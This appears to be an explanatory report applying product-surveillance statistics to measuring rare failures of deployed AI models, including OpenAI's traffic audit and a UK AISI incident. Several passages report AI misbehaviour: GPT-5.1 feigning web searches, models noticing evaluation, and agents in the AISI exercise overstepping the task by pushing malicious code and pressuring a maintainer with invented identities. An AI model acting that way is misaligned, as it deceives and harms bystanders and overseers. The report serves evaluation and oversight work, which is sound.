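At an intensity of 0.02, a buyer who ignored the record would be off by only about a third of a percentage point, so a clean record at this level of surveillance is almost no evidence. If an authority announces "no faults found" without saying how many products it tested, readers can't calculate how much confidence the record gives.

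The buyer has to estimate P from something else, such as the manufacturer's history or what it stands to lose by lying. When d is 0.95, a more suspicious buyer who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.95, fairly close to the first buyer's 0.99. When d is 0.04, the suspicious buyer ends at 0.51, and neither buyer's opinion changes much.

### Many clean years

Veterinary scientists have the same problem when a country claims to be free of an animal disease. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, which concerns the sheep disease scrapie, absolute proof of freedom is impossible, so the country has to accumulate evidence. The usual tool is a scenario tree, a diagram of every route by which an infected animal tests positive or is missed, with a probability on each branch. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* lists two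 main outputs: the "surveillance sensitivity", which plays the role of d, and the probability that the population is free of infection.

*Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of a parasitic tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, makes the same assumptions as the charger calculation: every result was negative, and false positives never occur, because vets follow up any doubtful result. A clean record also supports conclusions only about what was sampled. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a study of a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, leaves unsampled districts out of its calculation and restricts its results accordingly.

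Each clean year adds to the buyer's confidence if nothing changes. At an intensity of 0.04, a false declaration has a 66% chance of going undetected for ten years, so ten clean years raise the buyer's confidence from 0.80 to 0.86. This assumes that each year brings a new chance of finding the fault. If the inspectors' test cannot detect the fault, ten clean years justify no more confidence than one.

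The veterinary method also allows for the chance that infection arrives between one period and the next. For the charger, let q be the yearly chance that a true declaration becomes false, perhaps because the factory switches to a cheaper component. Confidence rises after each clean year, then falls because the declaration may have since become false. If a false declaration stays false until someone catches it, confidence at the start of each year settles at 1 − q/d.

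If the yearly chance of a new fault (q) is 1% and the yearly chance of detecting an existing fault (d) is 0.04, a buyer's confidence rises from 80% to 80.6% after the first clean year, then drops to 79.8% once the next year's risk is included. Over many years it falls to 75%, even if surveillance never finds a fault. With d at 0.5, it would settle at 98%. Thin surveillance may therefore fail to preserve even the buyer's initial confidence.

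### How many conversations it takes

The sensitivity of surveillance depends partly on how often the product fails. A laboratory that tests five chargers will probably notice a fault that affects every unit but miss one that affects one in 10,000. Most failures of AI models are like the rarer fault, since a model may handle a request well thousands of times before it does something harmful.

Call the chance of failure in one conversation p. The chance of no failure in that conversation is 1 − p, and in n independent conversations it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

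1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations, (1 − p)ⁿ has to equal 0.05, where p is the failure rate. Taking natural logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n conversations without a failure, an evaluator can likewise rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95% confidence.

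If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a reviewer needs to sample about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A reviewer who recognises only 80% of failures needs 375,000 for the same chance of catching one. A sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing the failure, so a clean result would raise the buyer's confidence only from 0.80 to 0.82.

Published evaluations are often smaller than that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930.

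Even a low failure rate matters when a model is used heavily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 failures a day. The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts only harmful answers as failures or counts every answer to a prompt the model should have refused, even if the answer is gibberish.

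The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of seeing at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates the two in a footnote about a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Those queries would produce one harmful output a day on average, but none on 37% of days.

A developer may also make a threshold claim that failures stay below a stated rate. One failure doesn't refute it. If the true rate is exactly at a limit of one in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 will contain three failures on average. An inspector would need to find at least seven before the chance of seeing that many fell below 5%.

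### A clean record from OpenAI

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) audited about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4, looking for kinds of misaligned behaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. They found none and concluded that no new kind occurred at a rate of 0.00286% (about one in 35,000) or more. This conclusion depends on the assumptions behind the audit.

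The rule of three would have given a limit almost seven times lower. Williams and colleagues were more cautious because they assumed their audit would notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours, any of which the audit might miss.

They also assumed that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for that is an earlier case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The audit would have found this behaviour before release, but it was fairly common. A subtle deception could be harder to recognise even after dozens of appearances. If the audit has only an even chance of recognising a new behaviour, d cannot be much above 0.5, however many conversations the audit covers.

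### What acceptance sampling controls

ISO refers scheme owners to several statistical standards for designing samples, including ISO 2859, which covers acceptance sampling, or testing part of a batch to decide whether to accept all of it. A plan might be to test 80 chargers from each batch and accept the batch if no more than two are faulty. A batch would pass about 95% of the time if 1% of its chargers were faulty, about 23% if 5% were, and about 1% if 10% were.

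The plan thus controls both the producer's risk of having good batches rejected and the buyer's risk of accepting bad ones. ISO 2859 arranges many of its plans by the average fault rate the parties will tolerate over a continuing series of batches. Inspection becomes stricter when too many recent batches have failed.

A batch that passes can still contain faults, and the probability that it is good still depends on P, the confidence someone had before testing. The usual plans also test far too few items to reliably catch rare dangers. If one charger in 100,000 could electrocute its owner, a sample of 80 would include such a charger less than once in 1,000 batches.

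### What there is to sample in an AI model

An inspector tests several chargers because they differ slightly. Copies of an AI model are identical, so testing a second copy under the same conditions as the first adds no information. Results vary with what people ask, who they are, when they ask, and which settings and tools the model has, so an evaluator has to sample these conditions instead of copies.

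Even a single prompt needs repeated testing, because most models choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

Small changes in wording also affect how often a model gives a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. An inspector who tested only the original wording could have asked the question thousands of times and honestly reported a clean record.

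Settings can also affect the result. The prompt stress tests mentioned earlier varied the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The failure rates of three models barely changed, but the rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell noticeably as the temperature rose.

A clean record supports conclusions only about the conditions sampled. OpenAI's audit covered two weeks of traffic and left out business accounts, access through the programming interface, its coding tool Codex, and conversations with attached files. The audit leaves those uses unknown, like the unsampled districts in Georgia and Armenia.

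### Clusters and new versions

The arithmetic so far assumes independent trials, but AI failures often come in clusters. If one user in 100,000 has an unusual setup that makes every conversation go wrong, and all users are equally active, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. An evaluator who draws 300,000 conversations at random from a large population of users still has a 95% chance of catching the problem. An evaluator who takes 100 conversations from each of 3,000 users also checks 300,000 conversations, but has only 3,000 independent chances of including that setup and will catch the problem about 3% of the time.

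A clean record can also miss failures that depend on timing. If a news event or a website change triggers a failure, every conversation from before then will be clean, and a larger sample from that earlier period won't reveal the problem.

A new version is an even clearer break in the record, because the old record describes a different model. Williams and colleagues measured extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies under GPT-5.2 and in 4.6 under GPT-5.4. The formula 1 − q/d shows how frequent releases limit confidence. If one release in ten introduces a fault that makes the safety claim false, even perfect surveillance between releases leaves confidence at 90% on the day of each launch. With a surveillance intensity of 0.5, confidence is 80%.

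Misbehaviour rates can also change without a new version number. For the typical category of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those periods, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation came from users and how much from the company.

### Random and targeted samples

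Public inspectors seldom choose products at random. The EU's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) advises authorities to target the products most likely to be dangerous, using complaints, sales volumes and the supplier's past record. It recommends random selection mainly when authorities have little information, as with new products or companies.

Suppose a market has 1,000 charger models, 100 of them from a careless importer. If 20% of the importer's models and 1% of the rest are faulty, then 2.9% of the whole market is faulty. Fifty tests on randomly chosen models would find one or two faulty ones, while fifty tests on the importer's models would find about ten. Targeting the importer is the better way to get dangerous chargers off the shelves. But the 20% failure rate in the targeted tests is about seven times the true rate for the market, and a reader couldn't tell this from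 the results alone.

The gap can be far larger for AI. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which its models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the prompts about violence. In ordinary traffic, the rate for the same category was 13.7 per 100,000, more than 1,000 times lower. The challenging prompts were also a poor guide to whether real rates were rising or falling. Of the 13 cases where a real rate changed by at least half, they showed the right direction in seven, while a simulation based on randomly chosen conversations did so in 12.

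Red teaming, in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave, has the same limitation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that it reveals where and how a model fails but not how likely the failure is. A red team that finds nothing provides some evidence of safety, since it looked in the worst places, but nobody can convert that evidence into a failure rate.

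An evaluator can correct for targeting if they know how much it raised the odds of finding a problem. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* describes a Swiss cattle survey that drew as many farms as possible from high-risk groups to keep the sample small. The model included the effect of each risk factor, so the epidemiologists could still calculate the survey's sensitivity. A charger inspector could correct the 20% in the same way if they knew the importer's share of the market and somebody had also tested other suppliers.

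### When most alarms are false

Nobody can read 300,000 conversations closely, so developers use software to flag suspicious ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. If failures occur once in 100,000 conversations, ten million conversations contain 100 of them. The detector would catch 90 and also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about 1% of the flagged conversations (90 of 10,090) would be real failures.

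The detector is still useful because it reduces ten million conversations to about 10,000 that people can check. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 840 hours. Without this check, treating the flagged share of 0.1% as the failure rate would overstate the true rate by a factor of 100. The veterinary studies can assume no false positives because someone investigates each positive result.

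A second detector with the same error rates would leave 81 true alarms and about ten false ones, if the two made their mistakes independently. Two language models that grade the same conversations probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Each extra detector also filters out some real failures.

Some graders raise far fewer false alarms than the detector in this example. OpenAI's grader flagged extremist content in only about one in a million GPT-5 replies, so its false-positive rate cannot be much higher than that. This does not show how many real cases it missed. Measuring that requires planting known failures in the traffic or searching the unflagged conversations by hand, and random searching is impractical when failures occur at a rate of one in 100,000.

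### Forecasting failures from small samples

Because direct sampling takes so many conversations, researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from far fewer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the fact that a prompt can be dangerous even if it never drew a harmful answer in testing. A model that almost always refuses a prompt may still give a harmful answer once in a million attempts. They call the chance that a prompt draws a harmful answer its elicitation probability.

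Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to succeed, and their probabilities of success tend to follow a pattern. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts will cut it by another third, to about 2.7 and then to 1.8. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then succeed about once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the small sample. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect the pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

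For its main test, "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used an AI model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all intended to extract instructions. It measured the probability that each of four Anthropic models would respond to a prompt with a particular harmful sentence. It then used small subsets of the prompts to forecast results for the rest. When it used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value.

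Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean one in 100 or one in 10,000. The probability of one fixed sentence is also a crude measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the earlier ones, but people trying to misuse a model have a strong incentive to write different ones.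 The largest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000, whereas a popular service may receive billions of queries a day.

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure the failure rate on each prompt. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then used the known difference between the two versions to calculate the original's failure rate. A targeted survey needs the same correction. Their method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. They tested small models on single questions, and the method requires access to the model's weights, which most outsiders lack.

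Reichherzer and colleagues studied failures that a developer has tried to train out of a model. They compared the model before and after that training, exaggerated the difference in reverse until the failure became common, and then worked back to the original rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the measured value. With about 1,000 labelled answers and a scan that needed no labels, they could estimate rates down to one in 100,000. But the method requires someone who already knows which failure to look for and has both versions of the model.

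Eshra and colleagues needed only the ability to send prompts and read replies. Their method estimates the probability of a behaviour by moving towards it in stages and multiplying the probabilities of the stages. It produced estimates with as few as 200 queries, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the behaviours tested were excessively long and repetitive answers, and the prompts came from an artificial distribution. The researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

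The best forecasts are also difficult to identify when the true rates are so small. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still works when a forecast is zero.

OpenAI has come closest to testing forecasts against real use. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used its failure rate to predict the rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the method did not beat the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst error was on calculator hacking by GPT-5.4, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulated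 environment and the real one, which OpenAI may be able to fix. The rarest failures are a harder problem. If a catastrophe occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

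## How a deployed AI system is sampled and tested

*Good Practice for Market Surveillance* sets out a routine for national authorities in the EU to follow when they check a product such as a phone charger. The inspector chooses a target, obtains a sample, checks the paperwork and the product, assesses the risk of any fault and gets the supplier to correct it.

There is no agreed routine for sampling and testing deployed AI systems. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed 87 papers on checking AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, covering a system's functions, infrastructure, interactions with people, security, compliance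 with rules and large-scale effects. It lists the obstacles to each but doesn't prescribe a method.

The routine for checking chargers is still a useful guide. Suppose a developer declares that its chat assistant gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations about medicines, and an authority decides to check the claim.

### Choosing a target

An authority may test a system in response to a complaint or an accident, or as part of a planned campaign. *Good Practice* recommends planned campaigns for faults whose effects nobody notices immediately, such as slow damage to health. Bad advice about medicines can be such a fault, because someone who takes the wrong dose and feels ill may never connect the two.

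Before buying a charger, the inspector checks ICSMS, a database that EU authorities share, to see whether another country has already tested it. An entry for an AI system would need a version and a date as well as a product name, since a result from March may not apply to the model that customers use in June.

The inspector also has to decide which product to test, because one model can power the developer's own app, a business edition, a programming interface and hundreds of other companies' products. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that they had no standard way to find out which websites use AI, or which models those sites use.

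How often to test a deployed system is still an open question. A sensible schedule would probably combine a test after each announced change with tests on random dates, because developers don't announce every change.

### Buying the sample

Inspectors usually collect chargers for testing without warning so that the supplier can't hand over an unusually good one. To test an AI assistant, they can open an ordinary customer account, because a developer that recognised an inspector's account could give it stricter filters or a better model.

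Even when an inspector uses an anonymous account, some models can detect that they are being evaluated. The inspector's questions therefore have to resemble those of real customers, including the spelling mistakes and missing details.

Testers may need more than one account to test an AI assistant. Free and paying customers can get different models, and developers often release a change to a small share of users first, so two people who ask the same question on the same afternoon may be using different versions. With a charger, by contrast, one unit is enough to reveal a design fault, such as a missing safety device.

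An inspector seals and labels the charger, and may keep a second sealed unit in case the supplier wants an independent test. No outsider can seal a model that runs on the developer's servers. The inspector can save every question and answer with the time, the settings and any version number, but can't repeat the test if the developer has since replaced the model. The closest equivalent to a sealed unit would be a copy of the whole system that the developer keeps unchanged until any dispute is over.

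### Which version answered

A charger has a model number on its case. An assistant's answer depends on several components, and the developer can change any of them without changing the product's name:

- the model itself;
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer usually can't see;
- filters, often called classifiers, which are separate programs that block certain questions or answers;
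- tools such as web search;
- settings such as the temperature.

Programming interfaces often offer both a dated version of a model, which is supposed to stay fixed, and a general name that points to the latest version. Testing the dated version makes the result easier to repeat, but customers of the app may be using something else. Even a dated version may fix only the model, so the filters can still change. The assistant's own answer about which version it is may be wrong, because it may come from old training data or from its system prompt.

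An inspector can look for hidden changes by asking the same questions at regular intervals. Because the answers are partly random, the inspector has to compare rates instead of single answers. Suppose the assistant refuses 10 of 200 questions in March and 30 of the same 200 in June. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would arise only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

This test shows that something changed but not which component. It can also miss a dangerous change that leaves most answers unchanged. An authority with the power to demand documents could compare the developer's change log with its own test results. If the answers changed on a day with no entry, the log is probably incomplete.

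Products that other companies build on a developer's model need their own tests. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on the model writes its own system prompt and may choose different filters, so a clean result for the developer's app doesn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot. The pharmacy may also have caused a fault found in its chatbot.

### Running the test

Inspectors normally read the documents first. They check that the declaration is complete, that the manufacturer followed the right procedure, and that its assessment was still valid when the product went on sale. For the assistant, they would want to know which version the developer tested, which questions the developer asked it, how the developer defined "dangerous" and who graded the answers.

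The inspector can usually test a charger against a technical standard that industry and regulators have agreed on. Without such a standard for the assistant, the inspector needs the developer's definition of dangerous advice. If an authority tests only against its own stricter definition, the developer can reply that it never claimed to meet that definition. The authority could test against both definitions and report the results separately.

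By the rule of three, the inspector needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. Asking 600 questions five times each reaches that total and shows which failures happen only occasionally. But if failures depend entirely on the question, the sample counts as only 600 conversations. Finding no failures would then rule out only failure rates above one in 200.

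*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, recommends using a language model to grade answers at scale, preferably one from a different family than the model under test. Human experts should check its judgments. The framework also recommends grading accuracy and safety separately, because an accurate answer can still be unsafe, for example if it helps someone harm themselves.

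In EU practice, the authority has to show that its samples fail, and the supplier then has to show that the fault doesn't affect the rest of the production run. The same division of the burden of proof would suit AI, since the developer is much better placed than the authority to show that a fault affected only one version or one group of users.

### From a failure to a correction

The authority next assesses how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Suppose the assistant has 50,000 conversations about medicines a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 500, or 100 a day. If one person in 20 acts on the advice, five people a day are at risk. The inspector can measure the failure rate, and the developer knows the number of conversations, but estimating how many people act on the advice requires evidence from outside the chat.

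In most cases the authority then tells the supplier about the fault, listens to its explanation and agrees on a voluntary correction. It checks the correction and issues an order if the supplier hasn't done enough. If the risk is serious, it can act first and hear the supplier afterwards, and it alerts other countries through the EU's Safety Gate system.

A developer that runs the assistant on its own servers might return to the previous model, add a filter, restrict a topic or retrain the model. A filter is quick to add but leaves the fault in the model, so the same advice may reappear when someone rewords the question or uses a product without that filter.

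The retest should therefore include new wordings and other products. It should also include harmless questions, because an assistant that refuses to discuss medicines at all would pass the safety test but be useless to patients. The authority should keep some of its questions secret, because a developer that knew all of them could train the model to answer only those correctly.

If inspectors find no fault in a charger, they may write to tell the supplier so, but they must never say that the product complies, because they haven't examined every aspect of it and the supplier might use their letter as a certificate. A letter about the assistant should also avoid saying that it complies, and should state the versions, dates, settings and number of conversations tested.

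### Other sources of evidence

An ordinary account shows what a customer gets, but an inspector has other sources of evidence with different strengths.

| Source | Who controls it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | The tester, though the developer can close them | The product as customers get it, with its filters and instructions | Very rare failures and the causes of failures |
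| Privileged access | The developer, unless the law compels it | What the model can do without filters, and sometimes why | How often failures reach customers |
| Usage logs | The developer or the company hosting the model | Real questions, failure rates and signs of misuse | What people do afterwards, and conversations nobody kept |
| Deployers' records | The hospital, employer or other organisation using the system | Results in the real world, such as a patient's treatment | Other organisations' experience and the causes inside the model |
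| Incident reports | Whoever reports the harm, and the body that collects the reports | Harms that nobody thought to test for | Harm that nobody noticed or traced to AI |
| Flaw reports | Outside researchers, then whoever receives the report | Faults that haven't yet hurt anyone | How common the fault is in ordinary use |

Privileged access can matter a great deal in testing. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

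Deployers' records are the natural way to learn what happened after a conversation. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers of health AI watch for changes in the system's performance, while the organisations that adopt it watch for safety problems in use. They think complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough on their own. But a hospital and a developer may be unable to combine their records for privacy or technical reasons, so neither may notice that certain answers lead to certain injuries.

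Incident reports are also a poor basis for estimating rates. Participants in NIST's workshops said that current reporting depends heavily on news coverage. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each has its own inclusion criteria. A harm spread thinly across thousands of people may not produce a recognisable incident.

### Usage logs and privacy

The developer's logs contain the best record of what customers ask, but people tell chat assistants about their illnesses, marriages and debts. To protect users' privacy, some developers study conversations in groups. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and then groups similar summaries. Analysts read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations.

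Rao and colleagues cite Clio's developers on the trade-off between privacy and detail. This trade-off is particularly awkward for safety work because an analyst may have to hide very small groups to protect individuals, and a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will often be in such a group. Clio also can't show what a user intended or what happened after the conversation. Even with names removed, the times and details in an incident report can identify someone.

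An authority could avoid reading private conversations by sending its questions to the developer and receiving only totals, such as the number of flagged answers about medicines. It would then depend on the developer's software to count correctly. It could test the software by using ordinary accounts to elicit answers that should be flagged, then checking whether the totals include them.

The developer has no record of some conversations, because business customers can often arrange for it not to keep their questions and answers. Even where logs exist, the developer's privacy commitments may prevent it from sharing them. The developer can still run an automatic check during each conversation and keep only a count of the alarms. Customers can also keep their own logs, but someone then has to persuade each customer to share them.

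These gaps are probably not random. Hospitals, banks and law firms have strong reasons to ask for such terms, and bad advice can be unusually harmful there. A low failure rate in consumer conversations may therefore be weak evidence of safety in some of the riskiest uses.

Logs can also be incomplete because a single request may pass through a model, a search tool and several companies' servers, each with its own records. Rao and colleagues list this fragmentation as a separate barrier, because an investigator may not be able to reconstruct what the system did.

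### Open-weight models

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it answers, and run it on their own computer. The developer receives no record of their conversations with the model.

A model released as downloadable files is easy to test, but its use is hard to observe. The files give an inspector a better sample than any hosted service can. The inspector can confirm the version with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, then keep a copy indefinitely, run as many trials as the budget allows, and repeat them years later.

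Testing a deployed model is difficult because users may change it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the research, that people have modified many open-weight models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can restore it. Modified image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

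A useful test should include versions of the model that the inspector has modified, since a determined user will modify it too. To learn how people actually use the model, the authority has to rely on companies that host it, public forums, incident reports and the products built on it. If the authority finds a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't retrieve the copies people already have.

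### The UK tests of July 2026

Testing with privileged access can reveal behaviour that customers would never see, but the results are easy to misread. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own towards a goal inside a simulated computer network.

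AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in ten of the runs that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm and disclosed the incident on 4 August, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported.

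AISI tested both models in a configuration that wasn't commercially available. To measure the most the models could do, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, and given the agents open access to the internet. The agents didn't escape from their test environment, since the internet access was part of the design.

Other features of the exercise encouraged the behaviour. Some task instructions contained errors that led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed their training made such an instruction unnecessary. But some agents went beyond the intended task even when they had everything they needed to complete it properly. AISI couldn't determine to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

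The figures imply that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These are not failure rates for the public products, and they are uncertain even as rates for the exercise because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but this is also weak evidence. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in one run in five would still have about a 13% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

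The tests were run without the filters, so they show that the models' training was not enough to prevent this behaviour, but not whether the filters would have prevented it. A filter for hacking might have stopped the malicious code but might not have stopped an agent from inventing a person to win an argument. To find out, AISI would have to repeat the exercise with the filters on, preferably with a replica of the internet instead of the real one.

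The incident also showed that the test itself can affect bystanders, a danger that charger inspectors rarely face. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It has since promised to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

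### Outside researchers and flaw reports

Authorities and invited evaluators can test only a small part of what a model does. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argue that developers should make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, meaning conditions that lead to unwanted behaviour, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Software companies have accepted reports of security holes from outsiders for years, and often pay for them.

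Longpre and colleagues propose a standard report form that would help developers reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. They want developers to accept reports about all kinds of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. They also call for a central system for sharing reports, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

Outside researchers need legal protection because developers' terms of service have prohibited much independent safety research, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A researcher who tries to defeat a model's safeguards risks losing their account or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise of protection for good-faith testing. Leading developers had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders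 to find and report flaws, but the Federation of American Scientists judged almost a year later that few had kept the pledge.

Someone looking for weapon instructions could claim to be a researcher, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rejects blanket immunity. Researchers would have to follow published rules and might have to prove afterwards that they did. Protection would cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a researcher without an account can't finish the work. This seems fair, although a developer would still have to decide which suspicious accounts to leave open during testing.

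Developers may also worry that they will receive too many trivial reports, or that researchers will publish a trick before anyone can block it. A standard form would make reports easier to sort, and an agreed delay before publication would allow time to block the trick. The delay can't help much with an open-weight model, because people can keep using the old version after the developer corrects the flaw.

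A further weakness is that a company's promise binds only that company. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, describes a safe harbour as an organisation's statement that it won't take legal action against researchers acting in good faith. In the AISI tests, some of the agents' actions broke the rules of GitHub, the website hosting the software project, and no promise from Anthropic or OpenAI could have excused that.

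Protection for testers has improved in some respects. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. But a test for dangerous medical advice may not count as security research. In January 2026, HackerOne published a safe harbour specifically for AI testing, which companies can choose to adopt. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can make similar commitments by contract without a new law. The EU's Code of Practice already includes a promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules.

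Reporting channels have changed less. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the databases of AI flaws and incidents as still fragmented, and participants in NIST's workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole. A researcher who finds that the assistant recommends a dangerous dose may have to report it separately to the developer, the pharmacy that uses the same model and a public database, and may not know which other companies need to know.

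## Whether checking keeps declarations honest: penalties and the record of product markets

When an inspector or an outside researcher finds a fault, the supplier can correct it. Checking is also supposed to prevent faults by deterring false declarations, an assumption made in ISO's draft. The strength of this deterrent depends on what the supplier stands to lose. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary products that governments, trade bodies and consumer groups have bought and tested.

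### When complying is cheaper than cheating

The argument for deterrence has four premises:

1. The supplier knows whether its product complies and what compliance would cost.
2. It expects someone to find a false declaration with probability d, the surveillance intensity.
3. If that happens, it will pay a fine and lose business.
4. It chooses whichever course costs less.

If all four hold, the supplier complies when

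cost of complying < d × (fine + lost business)

Suppose a charger maker could save €100,000 a year by using thinner insulation, and getting caught would cost it €1 million in fines and lost sales. At the 4% intensity from the earlier example, its expected loss is €40,000, so cheating pays. To change that, the authority would need an intensity above 10% or a total penalty above €2.5 million.

The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined at most €300 million. Suppose this developer has promised to finish certain safety tests before releasing a model, and finishing them would delay the release by a month and cost €50 million. How intensively regulators must check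 to make it keep the promise depends heavily on the penalties it faces beyond the fine.

| Loss if the Commission finds out | Intensity needed |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine plus €200 million in cancelled contracts | 10% |
| Maximum fine alone | 17% |
| A tenth of the maximum fine plus €200 million in cancelled contracts | 22% |
| A tenth of the maximum fine alone | No intensity is enough |

The lower rows matter because 3% is the maximum fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it considers the seriousness and duration of the breach.

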